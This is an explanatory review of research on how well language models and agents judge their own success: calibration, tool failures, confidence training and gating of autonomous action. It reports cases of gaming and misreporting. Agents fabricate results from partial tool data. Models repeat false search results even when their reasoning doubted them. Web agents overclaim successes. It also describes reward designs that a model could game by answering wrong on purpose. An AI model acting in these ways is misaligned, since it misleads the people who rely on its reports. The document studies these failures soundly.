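Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tried to separate the language of a question from the knowledge it requires. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated their chance of solving each problem, attempted it, then rated the answer. Kale used mathematics problems, logic puzzles and trivia in English, along with machine translations of them into Marathi, a language of western India. Native speakers also wrote 201 new questions about local events from Marathi news.

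Translation made little difference. The ECE never changed by more than about 0.05, whether the models gave their ratings before or after solving. The local questions were another matter:

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | English trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Local Marathi | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.521 | 0.579 |
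| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | English trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Local Marathi | 0.378 | 0.255 | 0.558 | 0.616 |

Kale interprets this as a substantial failure of self-assessment on local knowledge. ECE rose a lot, but a lower success rate can cause a rise that large by itself, as in the patch example. The AUROCs fell much less. GPT-5.4's were already low in English, and with 201 questions its drops of 0.03 to 0.05 could easily be chance. Claude's drops of about 0.09 are better evidence that sensitivity also fell. Kale acknowledges that the local questions differ from the translated ones in more than locality, so locality alone can't be assumed to explain the gap.

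Models' confidence ratings were usually better when they rated their answer after solving a problem than when they rated the question beforehand. On English mathematics, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.500 before solving to 0.791 after. On the logic puzzles, however, its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695 and its ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472, so working through a problem can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer.

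### Search raises confidence and code lowers it

An agent's tools can change its confidence even when they work as intended. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. One had no tools, one was prompted to use a tool, and one was further trained to use it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a program that ran the model's code for mathematics. The table gives each version's average confidence on questions that all three got wrong, so lower is better.

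| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The agent may then be confident simply because it searched.

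This is plausible, but the experiment changed the subject along with the tool, so the difference could partly come from how mathematics differs from trivia. Average confidence on wrong answers also doesn't measure sensitivity, because the AUROC could stay the same if search raised confidence on right answers by the same amount.

An experiment on models that answer from supplied passages suggests that bad evidence reduces sensitivity. In *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two 8-billion-parameter models answered questions using either one correct passage or the correct passage and two others. When the extra passages contradicted the correct one, the AUROC of stated confidence fell by 9% for one model and 16% for the other, while average confidence stayed about the same. Irrelevant passages lowered the AUROC by almost as much and raised average confidence, apparently because the models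 treated the extra text as support.

The effect of retrieved text also depends on the questions. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), one model's stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.77 on two versions of HotpotQA but 0.49 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions that require combining several facts. The paper attributes the low figure to wrong answers that already seemed plausible to the model.

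### When a tool fails quietly

Tools can also return wrong results, and agents are much better at noticing some faults than others. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, and in 26.8% when nothing was wrong.

These are hits and false alarms, so we can calculate a d′ for detecting each kind of fault. It is about 2.0 for explicit errors and 0.8 for plausible wrong values, if we pool all the agents and assume evidence curves of equal width. The agents noticed explicit errors about as well as Ruth judged the striped patches, and noticed wrong values less well than Sam judged the patches.

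Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found the same pattern in what agents tell the user. They caused faults in 2,100 runs by four agents that worked with files, databases and a local web server. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38% of runs ended with a wrong or unsupported answer presented as fact. When the system denied permission to read a file, only 15% ended that way, and in 78% the agent reported that it had no result. In one run, the agent received half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of the correct 48,750.

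Repeated failures don't seem to drive agents to invent answers. In 91% of runs where the data came back incomplete or garbled, the agent repeated the call at most once, which suggests that it usually hadn't noticed anything wrong. If so, its confidence report would contain no warning, though Kaynar and colleagues did not ask the agent for a confidence score.

An agent can also notice a problem and fail to mention it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted plausible false answers in the search results of 14 models. The models repeated the false answer 68% of the time, and 56% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without searching. Sometimes a model's reasoning included doubts about the result and even the right answer, but its reply gave the false one, rarely with a warning. Four frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude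 Opus 4.8, adopted false search results about half the time.

Yang and colleagues' results also make Xuan and colleagues' finding about code tools less reassuring. When the code tool returned a wrong number without an error message, the models adopted it 36% of the time, although they could solve 85% of the problems without the tool. Running code may temper an agent's confidence when the code visibly fails, but it gives little protection against a wrong result that looks normal.

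Lin and colleagues argue that an agent can't estimate the noise in its tools by introspection, because the noise is outside the model. But the tools' output can show some signs of it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pages that agents retrieved for HotpotQA questions with misleading ones. GPT-4o's score for matching the correct answer was 65.8 with the right pages, 52.7 with no pages and 2.8 with the misleading ones. For two smaller models, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to features of the first search, such as how many words the question shared with the retrieved page. It predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.85, or about 0.76 when the most obviously wrong pages were excluded. A monitor that checks whether a search result fits the question might therefore catch failures that the agent overlooks.

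### A changed website

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites and altered them in six ways, such as adding pop-up windows or scrambling the layout. Eight models attempted 149 tasks on the original and altered sites. The most harmful alteration made some buttons require an unannounced double click, which reduced the share of checkpoints the models passed from 54% to 26% on average. Computer science graduate students completed every task on every version.

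Under some alterations, the agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. Bai and colleagues conclude that the alterations impair an agent's ability to assess its own work. The ratio doesn't establish this, because it also depends on the success rate. Suppose an agent claims success on 90% of the tasks it completes and 50% of those it fails. If it completes half its tasks, it claims 1.4 times as many successes as it achieves. If it completes a tenth of them, it claims 5.4 times as many, though its ability to tell success from failure hasn't changed.

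Five out of six of this agent's claims on the altered site are false either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If only the success rate has fallen, the developer can correct for it with a few dozen checked cases, but no correction to the claims will help if the agent has lost the ability to recognise failure.

### Few direct tests

To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to measure the AUROC of the same agent's confidence before and after the change, and very few have done so. Rabanser and colleagues test agents for both robustness to a changed environment and informative confidence, but measure the two separately. Their robustness score is accuracy in the changed environment divided by accuracy in the normal one.

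*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) reports one direct test. GPT-4o-mini handled 114 retail tasks, first by writing its actions as text and then by using its built-in tool-calling system. A confidence score based on the consistency of repeated attempts had an AUROC of 0.759 with the first interface and 0.761 with the second. But the change in interface was mild, because the tools did the same things and the success rate hardly moved.

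Xuan and colleagues also directly tested a change of questions. They took search agents trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested them on SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions from outside that training. The 7-billion-parameter agent's accuracy fell from 61% and 55% on the familiar sets to 41% on the new one, but its AUROC rose from 0.563 and 0.551 to 0.776. The two smaller agents' AUROCs also rose. Unfamiliar questions can evidently make confidence more informative, perhaps because the agent can more easily tell when a search has found nothing useful.

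*VLAConf* (2026) reports that confidence in a robot's task success stayed useful when objects, cameras and lighting changed, after a light recalibration on the new setting.

### A new version of the model

The developer's agent may also change when its maker releases an update. In *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted confidence predictors to the record of a search agent, then applied them after reinforcement learning had changed how the agent reasons and searches. The AUROCs of three predictors that use the model's internal activity or intermediate predictions fell from 0.74–0.77 to 0.49–0.57. Of two others that rely less on such details, one barely changed (0.659 to 0.656) and the other improved (0.627 to 0.689).

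To find out why the predictors did worse on the new agent, Ren and colleagues looked only at questions where the old and new agents had the same search results and gave the same answer. The predictors still did worse on the new agent. Replacing its reasoning with the old agent's recovered between 11% and 52% of the remaining loss in performance, so the new style of reasoning accounts for part of it.

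Agreement between repeated answers was less affected by the training. Ren and colleagues had the agent answer several times from the point just before its final answer. How often it gave the same answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, both before and after training.

Updates can also improve stated confidence, but a higher AUROC may not mean that a model has become less confident in its mistakes. In Cacioli's atlas, the AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798 between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and from 0.565 to 0.771 between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Cacioli looked at the questions that each older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Gemma 4 got 83% of them right, and its confidence on the rest showed no clear change. Opus 4.5 got 35% right, and its confidence on the rest fell by 8 points. Opus had become less confident in its mistakes, while Gemma mostly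 made fewer of them.

### Instructions that forbid doubt

In *The Compliance Trap*, Kumar (2026) tested how pressure in the prompt affects behaviour that depends on a model recognising its limits. The 291 tasks included questions with no possible answer, ambiguous requests that called for a clarifying question, and draft solutions that might contain errors. Kumar gave them to 11 models under several conditions, producing 67,221 scored records. In the harshest condition, a message threatened the model with something like shutdown or replacement, and an instruction told it to comply. For the unanswerable questions, the instruction was to answer everything and not refuse.

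| Model | No pressure | Threat and instruction | Harmless message and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.3% | 49.0% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 67.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 66.6% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7% | 83.4% | 82.4% |

Eight of the 11 models became significantly less accurate, by 12 to 30 percentage points, when given both the threat and the instruction. The threat without the instruction had almost no effect on any model, while the instruction with a harmless message lowered the accuracy of the same eight. Kumar therefore attributes the losses to the instruction. This is only partly true for DeepSeek, whose accuracy fell about 9 points with the instruction alone and three times as much when the threat was added. Gemini and GPT-5.4 were less accurate with the harmless message than with the threat.

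The percentages that Kumar calls a metacognitive collapse measure accuracy on these tasks, not how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. The instructions also order the model to answer unanswerable questions, which forbids the behaviour that earns a point on them. DeepSeek's score on these questions fell from 100% to 15.7%, while its accuracy on answerable ones did not fall. A model that recognised every unanswerable question but obeyed the order to answer anyway would also lose points only on the unanswerable ones.

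In signal detection terms, the instruction may have moved the criterion for refusing without changing sensitivity, much as Servajean and Servajean's warnings mainly moved GPT-5's criterion. Asking for a confidence rating with each forced answer would help settle this. If the ratings were still lower on the unanswerable questions, the models would have kept their ability to recognise them. The developer could run the same check if her prompt tells the agent always to submit a patch. The agent would no longer decline bugs, but she could still see whether it reports lower confidence in the patches it would otherwise have withheld.

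## Can confidence reports be made more informative?

Rescaling an agent's confidence reports can correct their calibration but not their sensitivity, which improves only if the reports contain more information. Researchers have tried to add that information by training the model to report its confidence better, or by fitting a separate predictor to records of the model's work.

Ordinary training can make stated confidence worse. Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a lucky guess scores the same as an answer the model knew. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this kind of training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

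### A reward for the true probability

One remedy is to score the confidence report as well, using a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a model that reports the true probability. Suppose the reward for a report c is 1 − (c − Y)², which is 1 minus the Brier score, and success (Y = 1) has probability p. Then

expected reward = 1 − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

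Only the last term depends on c, and the reward is highest when c equals p. Some reasonable-looking rules don't have this property. If the reward is 1 − |c − Y|, the best report is 100% whenever p is above 50% and 0% whenever p is below 50%.

For an agent, Y can be the outcome of the whole task. The algebra is the same, but p is now the probability that the attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. The best report can therefore change at every step. The labels are also harder to learn from, because every step of a failed attempt gets a 0, including the good ones. The outcome also depends on choices the agent hasn't made yet, so p changes as training changes the agent.

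The Brier score rewards both calibration and sensitivity, but an overconfident agent can get most of the reward without any sensitivity. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence, which earns an average reward of 0.48. If it always reports 20% instead, its reward rises to 0.84, and perfect foresight would add only another 0.16. A large drop in calibration error after training may therefore mean only that the agent, like Agent A, now reports its average success rate on every task.

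### Answers and confidence together

A model that chooses its own answer also has some control over p. If the Brier score were the whole reward, the model could get the maximum reward by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting 0%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called RLCR that prevents this by adding 1 to the reward for a right answer. With an honest report, the expected reward is then 1 − p(1 − p) + p, or 1 + p². This is only 1 for a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0%, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

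The logarithmic score, another proper rule, doesn't work with this bonus because its penalties have no upper limit. A model less than about 65% sure of its best answer would earn more by deliberately giving a wrong one and reporting 0%.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them. They then tested it on more of these questions and on six other sets. The separate classifier in the table is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answer is right.

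| Confidence report | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary training, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR made stated confidence informative with almost no loss of accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training). On HotpotQA, though, the ordinary model's token probabilities ranked its answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, and rescaling could have fixed their calibration. RLCR's clearest advantage is on unfamiliar questions, though its ECE there is still high at 0.21. With training on mathematics instead, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics problems, well below the separate classifier's 0.78.

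Other attempts to use this kind of reward have been less successful. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a lightly tuned attempt on Qwen3-14B, in which average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% throughout 437 training steps. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error, but that the model's reports remained bunched at a few high values and it did not learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that models trained with RLCR almost never reported very low confidence. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model sometimes writes, so if a model nearly always writes 95, training has little chance to reinforce 30, even when 30 would receive a higher reward.

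### Teaching confidence by example

Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem by giving the model examples of the number it should write. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B answer each training question several times and measured how often the answers agreed. They used the rate at which answers with that much agreement were right as the target confidence.

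On new questions from the training subjects, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell by 0.57 on average and its AUROC rose by 0.17, with no clear change in accuracy. When the researchers used the raw agreement as the target instead, the AUROC was about the same but the ECE was 0.27 higher. The improvement in ranking therefore came from the agreement between answers, and looking up the success rates rescaled the confidence reports.

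Steyvers and colleagues also trained the models on a second format, in which a model sees two questions and chooses the one it is more likely to answer correctly. The next table gives GPT-4.1-mini's results when it rated single answers on subjects outside its training.

| Questions | Measure | Before | Trained on ratings | Trained on both formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
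| | ECE | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Medicine | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| | ECE | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Law | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| | ECE | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

AUROC also improved on new subjects, but much less than on familiar ones, and calibration on TruthfulQA got worse. Training models to rate single answers did not reliably improve their comparisons, nor did training on comparisons reliably improve their ratings. Training on both formats helped both models rate single answers, but it left Llama worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone. A developer therefore can't assume that training an agent to rate finished patches will help it choose between two bugs.

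In a preregistered experiment, Cacioli tried a similar method on Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the confidence target for that question, between 5% and 95%. As planned, Cacioli dropped every question where the model's most common answer was wrong, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. This also removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. The model learned to report high confidence whatever the question. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points.

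Putting the 893 dropped questions back raised the AUROC to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order scored 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not just from practice with the format. But Cacioli made this change after the planned test had failed, so the result needs replication. The model reported either 5% or 95% on 992 of 1,000 test questions. It was right on 22% of the questions where it reported 5%, and on 77% of those where it reported 95%. Its accuracy again fell by more than seven points, so wrong answers in the training data are unlikely to be the main cause of the loss. On exam questions, which it was not trained on, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

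### Saying yes or no to "do you know this?"

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, ask a model a trivia question in one conversation and whether it knows the answer in another. Their method, ESMA, rewards the two responses together:

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

A model can't raise its score by getting a question wrong on purpose, because a right answer never scores lower than a wrong one. To optimise a score that depends on two separate conversations, the researchers make many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights. They score each copy and shift the original's weights towards those of the copies that scored well.

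Type 2 d′ rose from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02 across five small models. This measure depends on how readily a model outputs "Yes", so the AUROC based on the probability of "Yes" is better evidence. It reached about 0.75 for all three Qwen models, and the 3-billion-parameter model had started at 0.601.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the models merely recognised familiar topics. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about invented events, then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia. Type 2 d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model's confidence reports depend on its own knowledge.

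The other published figures undermine this conclusion. The model answered 51.1% of the questions correctly, so it would have matched its results 48.9% of the time by always saying that it didn't know. Its reports matched them 49.0% of the time. With these figures, a d′ of 0.65 is possible only if the model said that it knew the answer to fewer than one question in 500. Unless one of the numbers is a misprint, the test provides almost no evidence about whether the model knew which new facts it had learned.

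### Training on the outcome of a whole task

Park and colleagues leave agents to future work. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara used the whole-task version of the Brier reward to train small Qwen agents in ALFWorld, TextWorld and WebShop. The first experiments used recorded attempts by an untrained 7-billion-parameter agent. The table gives AUROCs for predicting an attempt's outcome from a single step. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

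| Environment | Stated, untrained | Stated, trained | Trained, adjusted for step number and length | Token entropy, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.677 | 0.667 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.811 | 0.806 |

The adjusted figures for the untrained agent were all close to 0.5, so training taught the agent more than to count steps. But the untrained agent's token entropy was already a better predictor than trained confidence in ALFWorld, and nearly as good elsewhere. Training also made token entropy a worse predictor. Its AUROC fell to 0.399 in TextWorld and 0.430 in WebShop, because after training, entropy tended to be lower on steps that led to failure than on steps that led to success. The WebShop figures are imprecise, since those recordings contained only about 20 successes.

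The exact form of the reward made little difference to ranking. In a separate WebShop comparison, training with each of six confidence rewards gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping intervals, while training without one gave 0.559. One of the six, the absolute-difference rule, isn't proper, so an agent can evidently learn to rank its steps without learning to report true probabilities.

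Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, six per task, with four variants of the Brier reward. ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about 20% of its attempts. Most of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Always reporting 5.7%, the untrained agent's step-level success rate, would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

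The first three steps are better evidence of sensitivity, because step number alone predicts nothing in those steps. The AUROC over these steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, compared with 0.708 for an agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format. Training mainly helped the agent recognise which tasks would fail, and recognise them earlier. With random sampling turned off, the untrained agent reported 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, first-step AUROCs were between 0.642 and 0.700.

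The trained agents were no better than before at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Within-task AUROC, which measures this ability, was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 after, and no variant met the criterion Hathidara set in advance. The training method may be partly responsible, because when all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes every report on that task towards 0, however each attempt went.

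In TextWorld, the within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07. But the format-only agent did at least as well on this measure (0.517, compared with 0.506), so the confidence reward may not have caused the rise.

Training would give a developer earlier warning that some tasks will fail, but it didn't make the agent clearly better at choosing tasks. The 10% of early steps with the highest confidence led to success 56% to 66% of the time, up from 49% before training. However, attempting only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence would have given a success rate of 35% to 36%, no better than before.

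### A separate predictor

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* leaves the agent unchanged. Its method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), summarises the token probabilities from a whole attempt in 48 numbers. Some describe how the probabilities change between steps or vary within one, and others describe the first and last steps or the number and length of the steps. A logistic regression then combines them:

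confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of 48 numbers, and w and b are weights fitted to past attempts with known outcomes. Fitting such a simple model takes only a few hundred attempts, which helps because agent runs are expensive. The results below are for a version that drops the less useful numbers.

| Questions | AUROC, stated | AUROC, HTC | ECE, stated | ECE, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
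| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.655 | 0.752 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.593 | 0.706 | 0.454 | 0.102 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.614 | 0.644 | 0.656 | 0.031 |

On the first two sets, HTC improves both sensitivity and calibration. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE falls sharply but the AUROC barely changes. This would happen if the predictor mainly learned that the agent usually fails on that set.

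A predictor fitted to other exam questions (MMLU-Pro) ranked attempts at Humanity's Last Exam as well as one fitted to that exam, but it was poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.504. A predictor fitted to SimpleQA had both worse calibration and worse ranking on GPQA, with an AUROC of 0.629 instead of 0.706.

The paper's most ambitious test fitted one predictor to seven question sets and applied it to GAIA. Its ECE was 0.118, lower than the 0.142 of a predictor fitted to GAIA itself. But its Brier score was 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 from reporting 50% every time, and its AUROC was 0.647. The paper's description of this result as a step towards a universal calibrator therefore seems too generous.

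*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* tested HTC on three small coding models that worked with shell commands, databases and Python. HTC's AUROCs ranged from 0.575 to 0.800 across the nine combinations of model and environment. A probe that read the model's activations when it chose an action did better in eight of the nine. Neither paper compares successes and failures at the same task, so both predictors may mostly be detecting hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines this question for such predictors.

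### Is the score still the agent's report?

An HTC score is a confidence report in the broad sense, but the agent doesn't write the number and normally never sees it. The score is like a teacher's prediction of a student's exam mark from the crossings-out in the paper, which may be accurate but isn't the student's opinion of her own work.

A developer who only wants to know which patches to read should use whichever confidence score has the better record on similar work, whether it comes from the agent or a separate predictor. The source matters more if the agent is supposed to respond to its own uncertainty by asking a question or abandoning a bad plan. A separate predictor can correctly predict a failure that the agent doesn't detect, but the agent can't respond unless the harness passes the score back to it.

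HTC works only where token probabilities are available, and Ren and colleagues found that a predictor fitted to one version of an agent may fail on the next. But an agent has less opportunity to exaggerate its confidence when it doesn't write the number itself.

Requiring a report to express the model's own uncertainty can make it less useful. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful calibration, where confidence matches how consistently the model gives the same answer, from factual calibration, where it matches how often the answer is right. The paper's training method mainly targets faithful calibration, though it also rewards accuracy and factual calibration. If an agent wrote the same faulty patch in all ten attempts, a report of 100% confidence would be perfectly faithful,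 but a developer who relied on it would merge the bug.

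## How good must a confidence report be to decide when an agent acts alone?

A gate is a rule that lets an agent act alone when its confidence is above a threshold and sends every other case to a person. The right threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. Coverage, the share of cases in which the agent acts alone, depends mostly on how well its confidence separates successes from failures.

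### The threshold comes from the costs

Take an agent that places orders for a small company. Checking an order costs L in staff time, and a wrong order that nobody catches costs W. If an order is right with probability p, letting the agent place it unchecked costs (1 − p)W on average. Checking it costs L, assuming that the check catches every error. Acting alone is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)W < L

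or, rearranged,

p > 1 − L/W

If a check costs $5 and a wrong order costs $500, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. If a wrong order costs only $20, the threshold is 75%. If a wrong order costs less than a check, the agent should always act alone.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold has the lowest expected cost if the agent's probabilities are correct. It also shows that a constant bias in either direction raises the cost. If the ordering agent's reports are ten percentage points too high, it will place orders that are only 89% likely to be right. Each of those orders costs $55 on average, compared with $5 for a check. If its reports are ten points too low, it will never act alone, because an order would need a 109% chance of being right to reach the threshold.

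Reviewers also miss some errors. If a check catches only a share q of the errors, it is worth less, and the threshold falls to 1 − L/(qW). With q at one half, the threshold falls from 99% to 98%.

### From AUROC to coverage

A 99% threshold is useful only if some actions are that likely to succeed and the agent's confidence identifies them. We can estimate how often this happens from the Type 2 AUROC if we assume that half of all actions succeed and that confidence is normally distributed among successes and among failures, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group.

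Let the curve for failures have its centre at 0 and the curve for successes at D. The difference between a random success and a random failure then has a mean of D and a standard deviation of √2, so

AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

D = √2 × z(AUROC)

An AUROC of 0.85 gives a D of 1.47. A gate with its threshold at t passes these shares of the successes and failures:

h = 1 − Φ(t − D)

f = 1 − Φ(t)

Because successes and failures are equally common, 95% of the actions the gate lets through succeed when h is 19 times f. This happens at a t of about 2.31, where h is 20.0% and f is 1.05%. Coverage is the average of h and f, or about 11%.

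With an AUROC of 0.60, D is only 0.36. The curves overlap so much that h doesn't reach 19 times f until t is more than eight standard deviations above the centre of the failure curve. Fewer than one action in a quadrillion has confidence that high. The next table gives the coverage for other cases.

| AUROC | Right 90% of the time | Right 95% of the time | Right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
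| 0.60 | practically none | practically none | practically none |
| 0.70 | 0.6% | 0.02% | practically none |
| 0.85 | 23% | 11% | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 47% | 37% | 18% |

At the same AUROC, an agent that succeeds more often can take more of its actions alone. If 80% of its actions succeed, an AUROC of 0.85 gives 54% coverage at the 95% target. Kaddour and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 for reviews of finished patches, all lower than any in the table.

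The targets in the table are averages over all the actions that pass, but the cost rule is stricter because it applies to each action separately. The gate that is right 95% of the time on average also passes actions just above its threshold, which have only a 91% chance of success. The ordering agent needs a 99% chance of success on each order. With an AUROC of 0.85 and a 50% success rate, about four in 1,000 orders qualify. Letting those four through unchecked would save the company roughly $7, compared with a bill of $5,000 for checking all 1,000.

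### Low calibration error and no coverage

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) measured coverage directly, using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and 10,705 questions. Nearly all the questions came from the reading test SQuAD, with its passages included. The model answered 81% of the questions correctly.

They compared the score the model stated with its answer, a score from a second call asking the same model to judge the answer, and the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. They also trained two kinds of classifier to predict whether an answer was right. One kind used only the text of the passage, question and answer, while the other used the 2,304 numbers in the model's final layer at the last token. The table's last three columns give the share of answers that a gate could accept at each accuracy target.

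| Score | ECE | AUROC | 90% target | 95% target | 97% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second call to the model | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Internal-state classifier | 0.22 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |

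If you choose the score with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), you pick one of the two that can't be used for a gate. The stated score took only eight values, most of them close to the model's overall accuracy, much like Agent A's constant 80%. Even the answers with the highest stated score were right less than 90% of the time. The internal-state classifier had a much higher ECE because its scores were too low, but Platt scaling reduced its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing the ranking of the answers.

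The table also shows that coverage estimated from AUROC can be far off. For the internal-state classifier, the two normal curves predict 65% coverage at the 95% target, close to the actual 62.1%. For the token probabilities, they predict 41%, but the actual coverage is 15.4%. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while a strict gate uses only the top of it, and too many wrong answers had high token probabilities. Part of the internal-state classifier's lead might come from learning the mistakes of the program that marked both its training answers and the test answers, which token probabilities can't do.

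The classifier also makes review more productive. At the 95% target, 43% of the answers it sends to a person are wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

Alves and Vermeersch then applied the same scores, without refitting anything, to six other sets of questions, including biomedical questions and school exams. The model's accuracy fell to 65%. The internal-state classifier's AUROC held up fairly well, at 0.83 over all the answers, but a gate with its threshold fixed at 0.5 was right 88% of the time, down from 95%. Even with a threshold chosen on the new answers themselves, the classifier could pass only 20.7% of them at the 95% target, and every other score passed less than 0.5%.

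The stated scores came from a very small model, so a larger one might do better. The classifier was trained on about 75,000 graded answers, and few people will have that many finished agent tasks. Neither result comes from an agent taking actions.

### The thresholds that models already use

An agent that can ask for help has some threshold for acting alone, even if no one has set it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to measure this threshold in eight models from four families, using records of human decisions in five domains. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, which of two films a person would prefer, and whom people would save in a driving dilemma. The last domain served only as a check on the others.

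Each model also received a hint of known accuracy, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got the loan. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. The researchers fitted a straight line to how often the model passed cases on at each level of hint accuracy. The implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
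|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
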